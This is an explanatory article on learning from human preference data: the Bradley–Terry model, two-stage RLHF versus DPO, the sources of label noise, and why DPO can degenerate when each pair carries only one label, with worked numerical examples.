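# Learning rewards and preferences together when human feedback is noisy

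## How models are trained on human preferences

Preference training comes late in a language model's development, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate good example answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect two or more responses to the same prompt, record which one a person likes better, and adjust the model to produce the better-liked kind more often. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues pointed out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that comparisons are often easier to collect than answers written by experts. The field is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although some of its methods don't use reinforcement learning.

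*WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data in finished models, lists supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning as the three usual parts of a modern training recipe. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two model families with published recipes, use them in that order. Preference labels can come from heuristics or other models as well as from people, and the mathematics is the same in each case. The DPO stage of OLMo 3, for example, used 125,000 pairs built with a heuristic, 125,000 from a pipeline with a GPT judge, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs.

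### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, the response $y_w$ that the annotator marked as preferred (the winner), and the other response $y_l$ (the loser). The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. It is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over all possible responses $y$ to the prompt. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities.

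To learn from pairs, one needs a link between how good two responses are and how often people pick each of them. Most work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from a positive "latent strength" for each item. The chance of preferring one item to another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where the reward $r$ can be any number, gives the usual form:

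$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. The margin is the reward of the winner minus the reward of the loser. Under Bradley–Terry, it equals the log odds of the preference, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the chance that a person prefers the winner to the loser.

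Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of a forum post, and 11 of 20 people prefer the first of two candidate summaries. If those 20 people represent the whole population, $p$ is 0.55 and the margin is $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20. Call this the near-even pair. For a second post, 18 of 20 people prefer the first summary, so $p$ is 0.90 and the margin is $\log 9$, or about 2.20, which is about 11 times as large. Call this the clear pair.

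Real data contains both near-even and clear pairs. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reproduces two comparisons from the dataset behind *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Annotators split 11 to 11 on one and were unanimous on the other. Agreement rates roughly indicate where a typical pair falls. Two people picked at random would agree about 50% of the time on a near-even pair, and 82% of the time on a clear pair where 90% of people prefer the same option. The labelers in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

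Standard practice assumes the Bradley–Terry model, although real data may violate it, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, object that the model treats annotators as interchangeable, as if they all shared a single value system. On their account, the 11 annotators and the 9 who disagreed with them may want different things, and the fraction 0.55 is itself what is worth learning.

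That fraction is usually missing from the data. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), Fisch, Zayats and colleagues expect a practical dataset to hold one annotation per pair, "or at most a few". Halpern and colleagues report that most comparisons in the Reddit TL;DR summarisation set had a single labeler. Some datasets have more, and *Diverging Preferences* (2024) notes that MultiPref has four annotations per pair and HelpSteer2 has three to five. But when *ResponseRank* (2025) trained on MultiPref, it used one of the four annotations, drawn at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

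When each pair has only one label, the file records a prompt, a winner and a loser for both the near-even pair and the clear pair, so the two can't be told apart. The less popular summary is labeled the winner 45% of the time for the near-even pair and 10% of the time for the clear one.

### Reward model first, policy second

The older method of training a policy on human preferences has two stages after supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues used it at OpenAI to produce InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs of responses.

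The first stage fits a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers usually build it from the fine-tuned language model, replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the recorded preferences under Bradley–Terry:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

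The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the dataset. If a reward model scores both responses equally, it gives the label a probability of one half, and the loss is 0.69. The loss is 0.11 at a margin of 2.20 in favour of the winner and 2.30 at the same margin in favour of the loser. If the dataset held all 20 votes on the near-even pair, the average loss on that pair would be lowest at a margin of 0.20, the true log odds.

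In the second stage the reward model stays fixed and the policy changes. The objective is to earn a high reward without moving far from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two responses, a policy that splits it 55 to 45 has a divergence of 0.005, while one that splits it 90 to 10 has a divergence of 0.37.

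The penalty is included because a reward model is reliable only on responses that resemble its training data. Without the penalty, a policy can drift towards odd text that happens to score well, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token to limit this over-optimisation. They maximised the objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. In each round, the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO updates the policy.

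Developers still use this route. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an existing open reward model for reinforcement learning on 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset. The policy training uses only the prompts, not the preference labels that came with them.

### From the two-stage objective to DPO

Sampling from a large model throughout training is slow, and reinforcement learning can be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues showed that solving the second-stage objective analytically removes the need for a separate reward model and for reinforcement learning. The argument has four steps.

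**Solve for the best policy.** Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into a minimisation, for each prompt, of the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)$ over responses from the policy. Now define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$, the partition function, is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over every possible response and makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each response reweighted by its exponentiated reward. This does not yet help in practice, because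 nobody can sum over every possible response to find $Z(x)$.

**Turn the formula round.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

**Cancel the partition function.** The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, and in the difference the term disappears:

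$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\Big)$$

**Fit the policy to the labels.** This formula gives the probability of a human preference using only quantities that one can compute from two language models. Put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, and every response has a score that one can read off the policy itself, the implicit reward:

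$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The DPO loss is the same negative log-likelihood as for a reward model, with the implicit reward as the score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The implicit reward is positive when training has made a response more likely than it was under the reference model and negative when training has made it less likely. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model has an equivalent implicit reward that differs from it only by a constant for each prompt.

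Each update raises the log probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight proportional to $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$, so pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly get more weight. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so every implicit margin is zero and every weight is one half. Suppose again that the dataset contains all 20 votes on the near-even pair. At a margin of 0.20, the 11 votes for the first summary each have a weight of 0.45 and the 9 opposing votes each have a weight of 0.55. Both sides sum to 4.95, so their updates cancel. If the dataset contains only one vote, there is no opposing update to cancel it, which is one way DPO can end in a degenerate policy that gives almost no probability to the preferred responses.

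Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's output to the human-written reference about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. DPO offered similar quality with a much simpler training loop, which was enough for it to spread widely. Fisch and colleagues name Llama 3 and OLMo among the larger projects that adopted it.

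### Beta and offline training

The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalised for departing from the reference policy. For each of the two example pairs, if the reference policy gives both summaries the same probability, the closed-form optimal policy favours the first by odds of $\big(\frac{p}{1-p}\big)^{1/\beta}$. The table applies this formula to the four values of $\beta$ that Rafailov and colleagues tried in an experiment on film reviews. Each entry is the first summary's share of the two summaries' combined probability under the optimal policy.

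| $\beta$ | Near-even pair (11 of 20) | Clear pair (18 of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51% | 61% |
| 1 | 55% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 0.05 | 98% | over 99.99% |

At $\beta = 1$ the policy reproduces the split in the population. At $\beta = 0.1$ it strongly favours the majority's choice even when the majority is only 11 to 9, the reward is exactly right and no label is wrong. Reward maximisation is designed to sharpen preferences, and a low $\beta$ also increases the effect of an error about which summary is better.

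In the two-stage objective, $\beta$ multiplies a separate penalty, whereas in the DPO loss it only scales the log ratios. The two uses are equivalent when the data follow Bradley–Terry and the policy reaches the ideal solution. On finite data, $\beta$ in DPO can restrain the policy much less than a penalty would be expected to. Fisch and colleagues argue that it can slow the policy's drift towards a degenerate solution but cannot change where the policy ends up.

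DPO is also an offline method, meaning that it trains on a fixed dataset and samples no new responses. Ideally, the responses in that dataset come from the reference policy, but developers often reuse public datasets. When the model that wrote the responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a reference policy on the preferred responses to bring it closer to that model. *Rufus-Air* avoids DPO because it is offline, and applies the reward to responses the policy currently writes. An offline method can still use a reward model by scoring every response in the fixed dataset once, before policy training begins.

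### Three arrangements of reward and policy

Methods for learning from preferences differ in where they represent the reward. InstructGPT and *Rufus-Air* first learn an explicit reward or use an existing one, then train the policy against it. The labels affect the policy only through the reward model's scores, and developers can test or replace that model before training the policy. Fisch and colleagues' reward distillation keeps this order but replaces reinforcement learning with offline training, in which the policy learns to match the reward model's score differences.

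DPO leaves the reward implicit in the policy, so it trains one network with one loss. Its only evidence about a pair of responses is which one was recorded as the winner. For a near-even pair, that evidence is a single vote that could almost as easily have gone the other way.

A joint objective combines a reward target and preference labels in one loss. In *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) do this with Direct Reward Distillation and policy-Optimization (DRDO), which trains a policy on both the labels and the score differences from a frozen reward model. The reward model is trained first, so "simultaneous" describes only the policy's training. They designed the method with near-even pairs in mind, where a score difference close to zero can indicate that the two responses are about equally good, which a winner-and-loser label leaves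 out.

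## What makes preference data noisy

Papers on preference training use "noise" for at least four things: labels that mark the wrong option as preferred, pairs on which people are almost evenly split, groups of people who consistently want different things, and choices that fit no single reward. All four lower agreement between annotators, and they look alike in a dataset with one label per pair. They need different treatment because only the first kind has a correct label to restore.

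### Four kinds of noise

A flipped label records the reverse of what the annotator prefers, for example because they misread a summary or clicked the wrong button. Some papers instead count a label as flipped when it disagrees with the majority's preference. On the clear pair, 2 of 20 people sincerely prefer the second summary, so both of their votes count as flips under this standard, even though they match those people's own preferences.

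In a near-even pair, the true chance of preferring either response is close to one half, so neither label is wrong. Nath and colleagues therefore distinguish near-even pairs, which reflect real variability in human choice, from flipped labels. Developers usually handle flips by smoothing the labels, excluding data or using a known flip rate.

Stable disagreement between groups can produce the same vote as indifference. Suppose that 11 of 20 people always prefer a short summary and 9 always prefer a detailed one. The count could be the same if all 20 were nearly indifferent, but then some might choose differently next week. In *PrefMoE*, a paper on training robots from preferences, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish conflict between annotators from one annotator's inconsistency over time. They argue that a single reward model averages criteria that shouldn't be combined. Nath and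 colleagues set group disagreement aside but accept that it may explain some of the near-even pairs.

Some sets of choices fit no reward function. The simplest case is a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward function that scores A above B and B above C must also score A above C, so it can't match all three preferences. One confused annotator can produce a cycle, and so can three groups that are each consistent. If a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, each preference in the cycle has a two-thirds majority.

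Choices can also be inconsistent with any single reward function even when they don't form a cycle. In an example from Nath and colleagues, 90% of people prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$ and two thirds prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$. Under Bradley–Terry, the rewards of $y_2$ and $y_3$ must exceed that of $y_1$ by $\log 9$ and $\log 2$, so 82% of people should prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$. If people instead split evenly between $y_2$ and $y_3$, no three rewards fit all the comparisons, and the fitted rewards depend on how often each pair appears in the data. A near-even pair alone fits the model exactly, with two nearly equal rewards, so Nath and colleagues' claim that Bradley–Terry models can't perfectly capture near-even pairs is true only of certain combinations of pairs. A dataset with only two responses per prompt can't reveal either this problem or a cycle.

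### How flips change the observed preference

Let $p$ be the chance that a person prefers the first response, and let $e$ be the chance that the file records the reverse of that person's preference. A label for the first response comes either from someone who prefers it and whose label is right, or from someone who prefers the second and whose label is flipped:

$$\text{observed} = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)$$

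With 20% flips, the share of labels for the first summary falls from 0.55 to 0.53 on the near-even pair and from 0.90 to 0.74 on the clear pair. The corresponding margins fall from 0.20 to 0.12 and from 2.20 to 1.05. Flips therefore make clear preferences look closer but barely change near-even ones. As long as the flip rate $e$ is below one half, the majority's choice still gets most of the labels if enough are collected.

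Solving the formula for $p$ gives the true preference, $(\text{observed} - e)/(1-2e)$, but calculating it requires knowing $e$. The table shows true preferences consistent with an observed rate of 0.70.

| Flip rate | True preference | True margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 1.61 |
| 30% | 1.00 | infinite |

An observed preference rate of 0.70 is equally consistent with a true rate of 0.70 and no flipped labels, or a true rate of 0.83 and 20% flipped labels, since $0.8 \times 0.833 + 0.2 \times 0.167 = 0.70$. A thousand more annotators would make the 0.70 estimate more precise but would not rule out any row of the table. A reward model that fits the raw labels would learn a margin of 0.85 in all four cases.

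The flip rate may also differ between examples. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general formula in which the rate depends on the example and on the direction of the flip. The method is for feedback on single responses, such as likes, but the paper illustrates the point with pairs. In one pair, the user asks for a 10 AM meeting and a response changes the time to 2 PM, and few annotators would label that pair wrongly. In another, one response offers practical help and the other offers empathy, and the labels vary more.

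A single correction for the whole dataset would treat easy and hard pairs alike. Suppose that labels are flipped 10% of the time on easier pairs and 30% of the time on harder ones, for an average of 20%. If 70% of the observed labels favor one option, the true share is 75% for an easier pair and 100% for a harder one, but a correction based on the average gives 83% for both.

In the empathy example, what counts as noise also depends on what one takes the true preference to be. Pan and colleagues suppose that it favours practical help, so they treat votes for empathy as noise. Someone who thinks that people reasonably differ here would say the same votes reflect a near-even preference or a stable disagreement.

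### What could tell the causes apart

A single label is one draw from the observed probability, so it gives little information about that probability and can't separate $p$ from $e$. Halpern and colleagues used only datasets with at least two independent labels per pair, the minimum for estimating disagreement. Two is still very few, since even 20 labels leave a standard error of about 11 percentage points on the near-even pair.

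Labels from different people also can't show whether each person is sure, but asking the same person again can. The three populations in this table all produce an observed rate of 0.70, and two randomly chosen people would agree equally often in each. The figures assume errors in the two sessions are independent.

| Population | Two people agree | Same person agrees on a retest |
|---|---|---|
| 70% firmly prefer the first response, no flips | 58% | 100% |
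| 83% firmly prefer it, 20% of labels flipped | 58% | 68% |
| Everyone wavers and picks it 70% of the time | 58% | 58% |

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of preferences about how language models use memory, reports a retest in which ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same side in 68.0% of them. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". One would expect stronger preferences to be more consistent, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

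If all ten people had firm preferences, 68% agreement would imply that they gave the wrong label about 20% of the time in each session. Agreement would be the same if they never made mistakes but chose their usual favourite only 80% of the time. A retest can therefore show that the inconsistency is within individuals, but not whether it comes from error or indecision.

Confidence ratings measure indecision more directly. In the TL;DR summarisation data, labelers rated their confidence from 1 to 9, with a mean of 5.01 in the training set that Nath and colleagues used. Nath and colleagues treat low confidence as a sign that preferences within a pair are nearly even. This sign is imperfect because two groups with opposite tastes could split 11 to 9 even if everyone were certain. A split vote with high confidence would suggest stable disagreement.

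A small set of trusted labels can help estimate how often ordinary labels are flipped. Pan and colleagues note that noisy feedback alone is generally not enough to identify flip rates that vary by example. They calibrate the rates against a few examples with trusted labels, which developers could get from expert audits or repeated annotation. Suppose that trusted labels favour the first response 83% of the time and ordinary labels on comparable pairs favour it 70% of the time. The flip rate is then $(0.83 - 0.70)/(2 \times 0.83 - 1)$, or about 20%. Near-even pairs are almost useless for this calculation, because flips hardly change their observed rates and auditors have no right answer to find.

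Along with retesting, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends rewording questions and randomising the order of options, which are both checks used in survey research. If an equivalent wording changes the answer, the annotator may have formed the preference on the spot. Consistency checks, including retests, don't catch differences in how people read the question. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Annotators who differ in this way would look like two groups with different values, although the remedy is a clearer question.

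### How much annotators disagree

Agreement rates are easier to find than flip rates, and converting one into the other requires an assumption about why labelers disagree. If every pair had one right answer, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers would mean that about 16% of labels were flipped. That figure would also fit a dataset with no flips in which 84% of people prefer the more popular response in every pair.

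More recent figures vary with the task and the annotators. *TaP* (2025), which describes a system for generating preference data, reports nearly 80% agreement among people on 300 sampled prompts. Language models that labeled the same material agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, but models can share a bias, so this doesn't show that their labels are more accurate. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that, in one test, human-guided models matched existing human labels more often than new human annotations did. It concludes that some preferences remain ill-defined or differ between people even under a structured protocol.

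Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, a preprint by an independent researcher, looked for differences between groups of annotators. The study used MultiPref, which contains 10,461 comparisons, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two experts, all of whom could declare a tie. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items, so a majority label for the experts would depend on a tie-breaking rule for about half the data. Jha's main analysis therefore kept only the 2,885 items on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowdworkers and the experts gave different labels on 23.6% of these items and named opposite winners on 9.2%. On 246 comparable items from the MT-Bench benchmark, the benchmark's creators and recruited experts gave different labels on 30.5% and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

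These reversals could reflect different standards among experts and crowdworkers, but chance could produce many of them. If all four annotators came from one population in which 80% of people prefer the first response, and none chose a tie, the two pools would pick opposite winners on 11% of the items where each pool is unanimous. Two labels per pool are too few to distinguish a stable difference between the groups from a moderately uneven preference that both groups share.

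Jha also found that disagreement between the pools hardly changed with the quality gap between the two models that wrote the responses, ranging from 48.1% to 51.4% across three bands. The gap describes the models' overall quality, and a strong model and a weak one can still write equally good answers to a particular prompt, so this result does not necessarily count against the idea that close pairs have noisier labels.

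Labels from language models are also noisy. Jha tested three open models as judges, and they reversed their choices on 23.7% to 44.6% of items when he swapped the order of the responses. These errors depend on position, so a developer can detect them by showing every pair in both orders. All three models agreed with the crowd 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts, which suggests that the two groups of annotators aren't interchangeable.

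Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent annotators can shift results in one direction. In two datasets of human ratings, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm judgment on 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random flips in both directions would normally weaken a majority without reversing it. However, some of the shift may come from removing a group with different views.

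Equal scores give another rough measure of how many pairs are near-even. Nath and colleagues found that about 17% of pairs in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset scored by GPT-4, contained two responses with equal scores. The share of pairs on which people would split evenly could differ, because GPT-4 may give equal scores to responses that most people would tell apart and unequal scores to responses that people would find near-even.

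### Adding noise on purpose

Experiments with artificial noise avoid the identification problem because the experimenter decides which labels are wrong. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, ran such experiments for summarisation and dialogue. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. They generated eight responses to each prompt with a 770-million-parameter language model and grouped the responses into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with a chosen amount of noise, trained the language model on them with DPO, and measured how often the reward model scored its outputs above those of the starting model.

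The experiments used three kinds of noise. Random noise flipped each label with the same probability. Stochastic noise picked the option with the higher reward as the winner with probability $\sigma(\text{margin}/\gamma)$, where the margin is the difference between the two rewards. Errors were therefore more likely when the rewards were close, and a higher $\gamma$ meant more noise. Gaussian noise added a random error to each reward before comparing them, which imitates an inaccurate reward model.

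At the same noise rate, all three did similar damage. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise but became harmful at 50%, where the labels carry no information. Increasing $\beta$ generally didn't help and sometimes made results worse.

These results are for small models from 2024, with one type of noise at a time, and the exact curve may not hold for current models. The simulated truth also came from a reward model trained on real, imperfect labels. Yuan and colleagues come closer to practice by flipping 10%, 20% or 30% of human labels that already contain natural noise.

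Gao and colleagues call any label noisy if it contradicts the order of the true rewards, so a sincere minority vote counts as an error. This definition greatly raises the measured noise rate. Their stochastic procedure is exactly the Bradley–Terry model at $\gamma = 1$. It produced 20% noise on the summaries at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 25% at $\gamma = 1.25$, and 25% noise on the dialogues at $\gamma = 0.75$ and 30% at $\gamma = 1.06$. Annotators who followed Bradley–Terry perfectly and never clicked the wrong button would therefore produce between 20% and 25% "noise" on the summaries and nearly 30% on the dialogues. Gao and colleagues cite earlier papers to put the noise in preference datasets at 20% to 40%, and pairs with similar rewards could account for much of it.

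The type of noise did affect whether filtering out noisy pairs helped. The filter kept only the pairs on which the true reward implied a preference above a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.8 discarded more than half the data but still consistently improved results under stochastic and Gaussian noise. It didn't help against random flips.

Of the two example pairs, a threshold of 0.8 discards the near-even one, at 0.55, and keeps the clear one, at 0.90. Under stochastic noise with $\gamma = 1$, the discarded pair has a 45% chance of a "wrong" label and the remaining pair has a 10% chance, so filtering lowers the average noise. If 20% of all labels are instead flipped at random, both pairs are equally likely to have a wrong label, and filtering only makes the dataset smaller. Gao and colleagues could filter by the true reward, but a developer with real data has only an estimate of it.

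## Why DPO can fail on uncertain preferences

DPO fits the policy to the recorded labels by maximum likelihood. When a pair has many labels, the loss is lowest at the margin that matches the split among annotators. When a pair has only one label, a larger margin always gives a lower loss, so there is no finite minimum. This is the usual theoretical explanation for why some DPO policies give very little probability to the responses people preferred. Nath and colleagues extend it to pairs on which annotators are almost evenly split.

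### The loss of a single pair

Let $m$ be the implicit reward of the first response minus that of the second. Each label for the first response adds $-\log\sigma(m)$ to the loss, and each label for the second adds $-\log\sigma(-m)$. If a share $p$ of the labels favours the first response, the average loss and its slope are

$$L_p(m) = -p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{dL_p}{dm} = \sigma(m) - p$$

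The curve is convex and has its minimum where $\sigma(m) = p$, or $m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With enough labels, the minimum is at about 0.20 for the near-even pair and 2.20 for the clear pair. The near-even curve is almost flat around its minimum, with a loss of 0.688 there and 0.693 at a margin of zero.

If a pair has only one label, and it favors the first response, that response's share of the labels is 1, however the population is split. The slope of the loss is then $\sigma(m) - 1$, which is negative at every finite margin. The loss therefore keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.69 at a margin of 0 to 0.01 at 4.60 and 0.0001 at 9.21, but never reaches zero. The two example pairs have identical loss curves if each has a single label favoring the first summary.

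How much this matters depends on what the margin is used for. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) treats the DPO loss as a smooth substitute for counting the pairs that the policy orders correctly. Margins of 0.2 and 20 are equally good by that standard, but they are very different estimates of how strongly people prefer a response, and the policy's probabilities depend on that strength.

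A few more labels help only if they disagree. Five labels are unanimous 7% of the time on the near-even pair and 59% of the time on the clear pair. Repeated annotation therefore soon gives the loss a finite minimum on most near-even pairs, but on many clear pairs it still has none.

### From an infinite margin to a degenerate policy

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues start from a more general objective. The policy maximises the average of some increasing function $\Psi$ of the probability that people prefer its response to a comparison response, minus a KL penalty. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that this objective has the same optimum as DPO if $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$ and preferences follow Bradley–Terry.

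Log odds rise steeply as a preference probability nears 1. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.59 adds 0.36 to the log odds, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 2.40. At exactly 1, the log odds and therefore the reward difference are infinite, so the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability for any finite $\beta$. Few preferences are unanimous across a population, but a pair with only one label has an observed preference of exactly 1. Azar and colleagues' method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the preference probability in place of its log odds.

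Fisch and colleagues turn the argument into a proof about finite datasets. They assume that every pair has one recorded winner and that no response appears in more than one pair. They also give the policy a separate parameter for each response, so training can change one pair's margin without affecting another's. Minimising the total loss then means minimising each pair's loss separately. Each loss approaches zero only as its margin goes to infinity, so minimising the total loss drives every margin to infinity, for any $\beta$ above zero.

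An infinite margin requires the winner to be infinitely more likely than the loser, relative to the reference policy. The winner's probability can't exceed 1, so the loser's must go to zero. The winner's probability only has to stay above zero, so the remaining probability can go to any response that never appears as a loser, including text that appears nowhere in the dataset.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives the two summaries equal probability and $\beta$ is 0.1. One policy gives the preferred summary a probability of 0.9 and the rejected one $10^{-20}$. Another gives the preferred summary $10^{-6}$ and the rejected one $10^{-26}$. Both have a loss of about 0.01, although the second almost never generates the preferred summary.

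Fisch and colleagues' result therefore describes a set of policies that all minimise the loss. Some of them are good, such as a policy that puts nearly all its probability on the winners. The proof doesn't determine which of these policies training will reach. That depends on how the model is built and how its parameters change.

### A bag-of-words example

Fisch and colleagues show how training can reach a bad optimum by analysing a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a weight and picks every word in a response independently. The DPO gradient raises the weights of words that occur more often in the winner than in the loser and lowers the weights of those that occur less often. Words that occur equally often in both keep their weights.

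Suppose a vocabulary has three words with equal starting weights, and "brief summary" is the winner and "vague summary" the loser. Training raises the weight of "brief" by $\tau$, lowers the weight of "vague" by $\tau$, and leaves "summary" unchanged, so the margin is $2\beta\tau$. The table shows what happens at $\beta = 0.1$.

| $\tau$ | Margin | "brief summary" | "vague summary" | "brief brief" |
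|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 16.3% | 2.2% | 44.3% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 4.5% | 0.01% | 90.3% |
| 11 | 2.2 | 0.002% | under 0.001% | over 99.99% |

The winner contains a word whose weight doesn't rise, so a response that repeats "brief" becomes more probable than the winner. Fisch and colleagues prove that, in general, probability moves towards a response made entirely of the word that most distinguishes the winner from the loser. They also prove that an upper bound on the winner's probability never rises during training. The probability can rise at first, as it does here, before the falling bound forces it down.

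The last row has a margin of 2.2, which is correct for the clear pair, so the policy in this model can degenerate even when the margin is finite and accurate. At $\beta = 1$, the same margin requires a weight change of only 1.1, and the winner still has a probability of 16%. Having one label per pair makes the margin grow without limit, but the shared word weights determine where the probability goes.

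A real language model conditions each token on the text before it, so it can learn to write "brief" once and then "summary". The example shows a mechanism and doesn't predict how fast a large model would degenerate. But *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) cites several papers that found DPO lowering the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses in practice.

### What a larger beta does

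The margin is $m = \beta h$, where $h$ is the log of the factor by which training has changed the odds of the winner against the loser. For a single label, the loss falls with $h$ at the rate $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, which shrinks as $h$ grows but never reaches zero, whatever the value of $\beta$.

If small gradient steps update $h$ directly, it grows roughly as $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(\beta^2 t)$, where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. At $t = 10{,}000$, $h$ is about 46 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 9 for $\beta = 1$. After a hundred times more training, $h$ is about 92 and 14, respectively. The larger $\beta$ greatly reduces the change in the policy, but $h$ keeps growing in both cases. In the two-stage method, a reward model with a margin of 2.20 would fix the optimal $h$ at 22 for $\beta = 0.1$ and at 2.2 for $\beta = 1$, however long training lasted.

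Training runs are finite, so slowing the drift can still help. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), which tested training methods for language models on puzzles, found that DPO needed a larger $\beta$ to train stably and avoid overfitting on familiar kinds of puzzle. On unfamiliar kinds, DPO didn't beat the supervised starting model even at the best $\beta$. According to *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, a $\beta$ large enough to prevent overfitting also introduces a large bias, because it limits the policy's improvement even where the reward is right.

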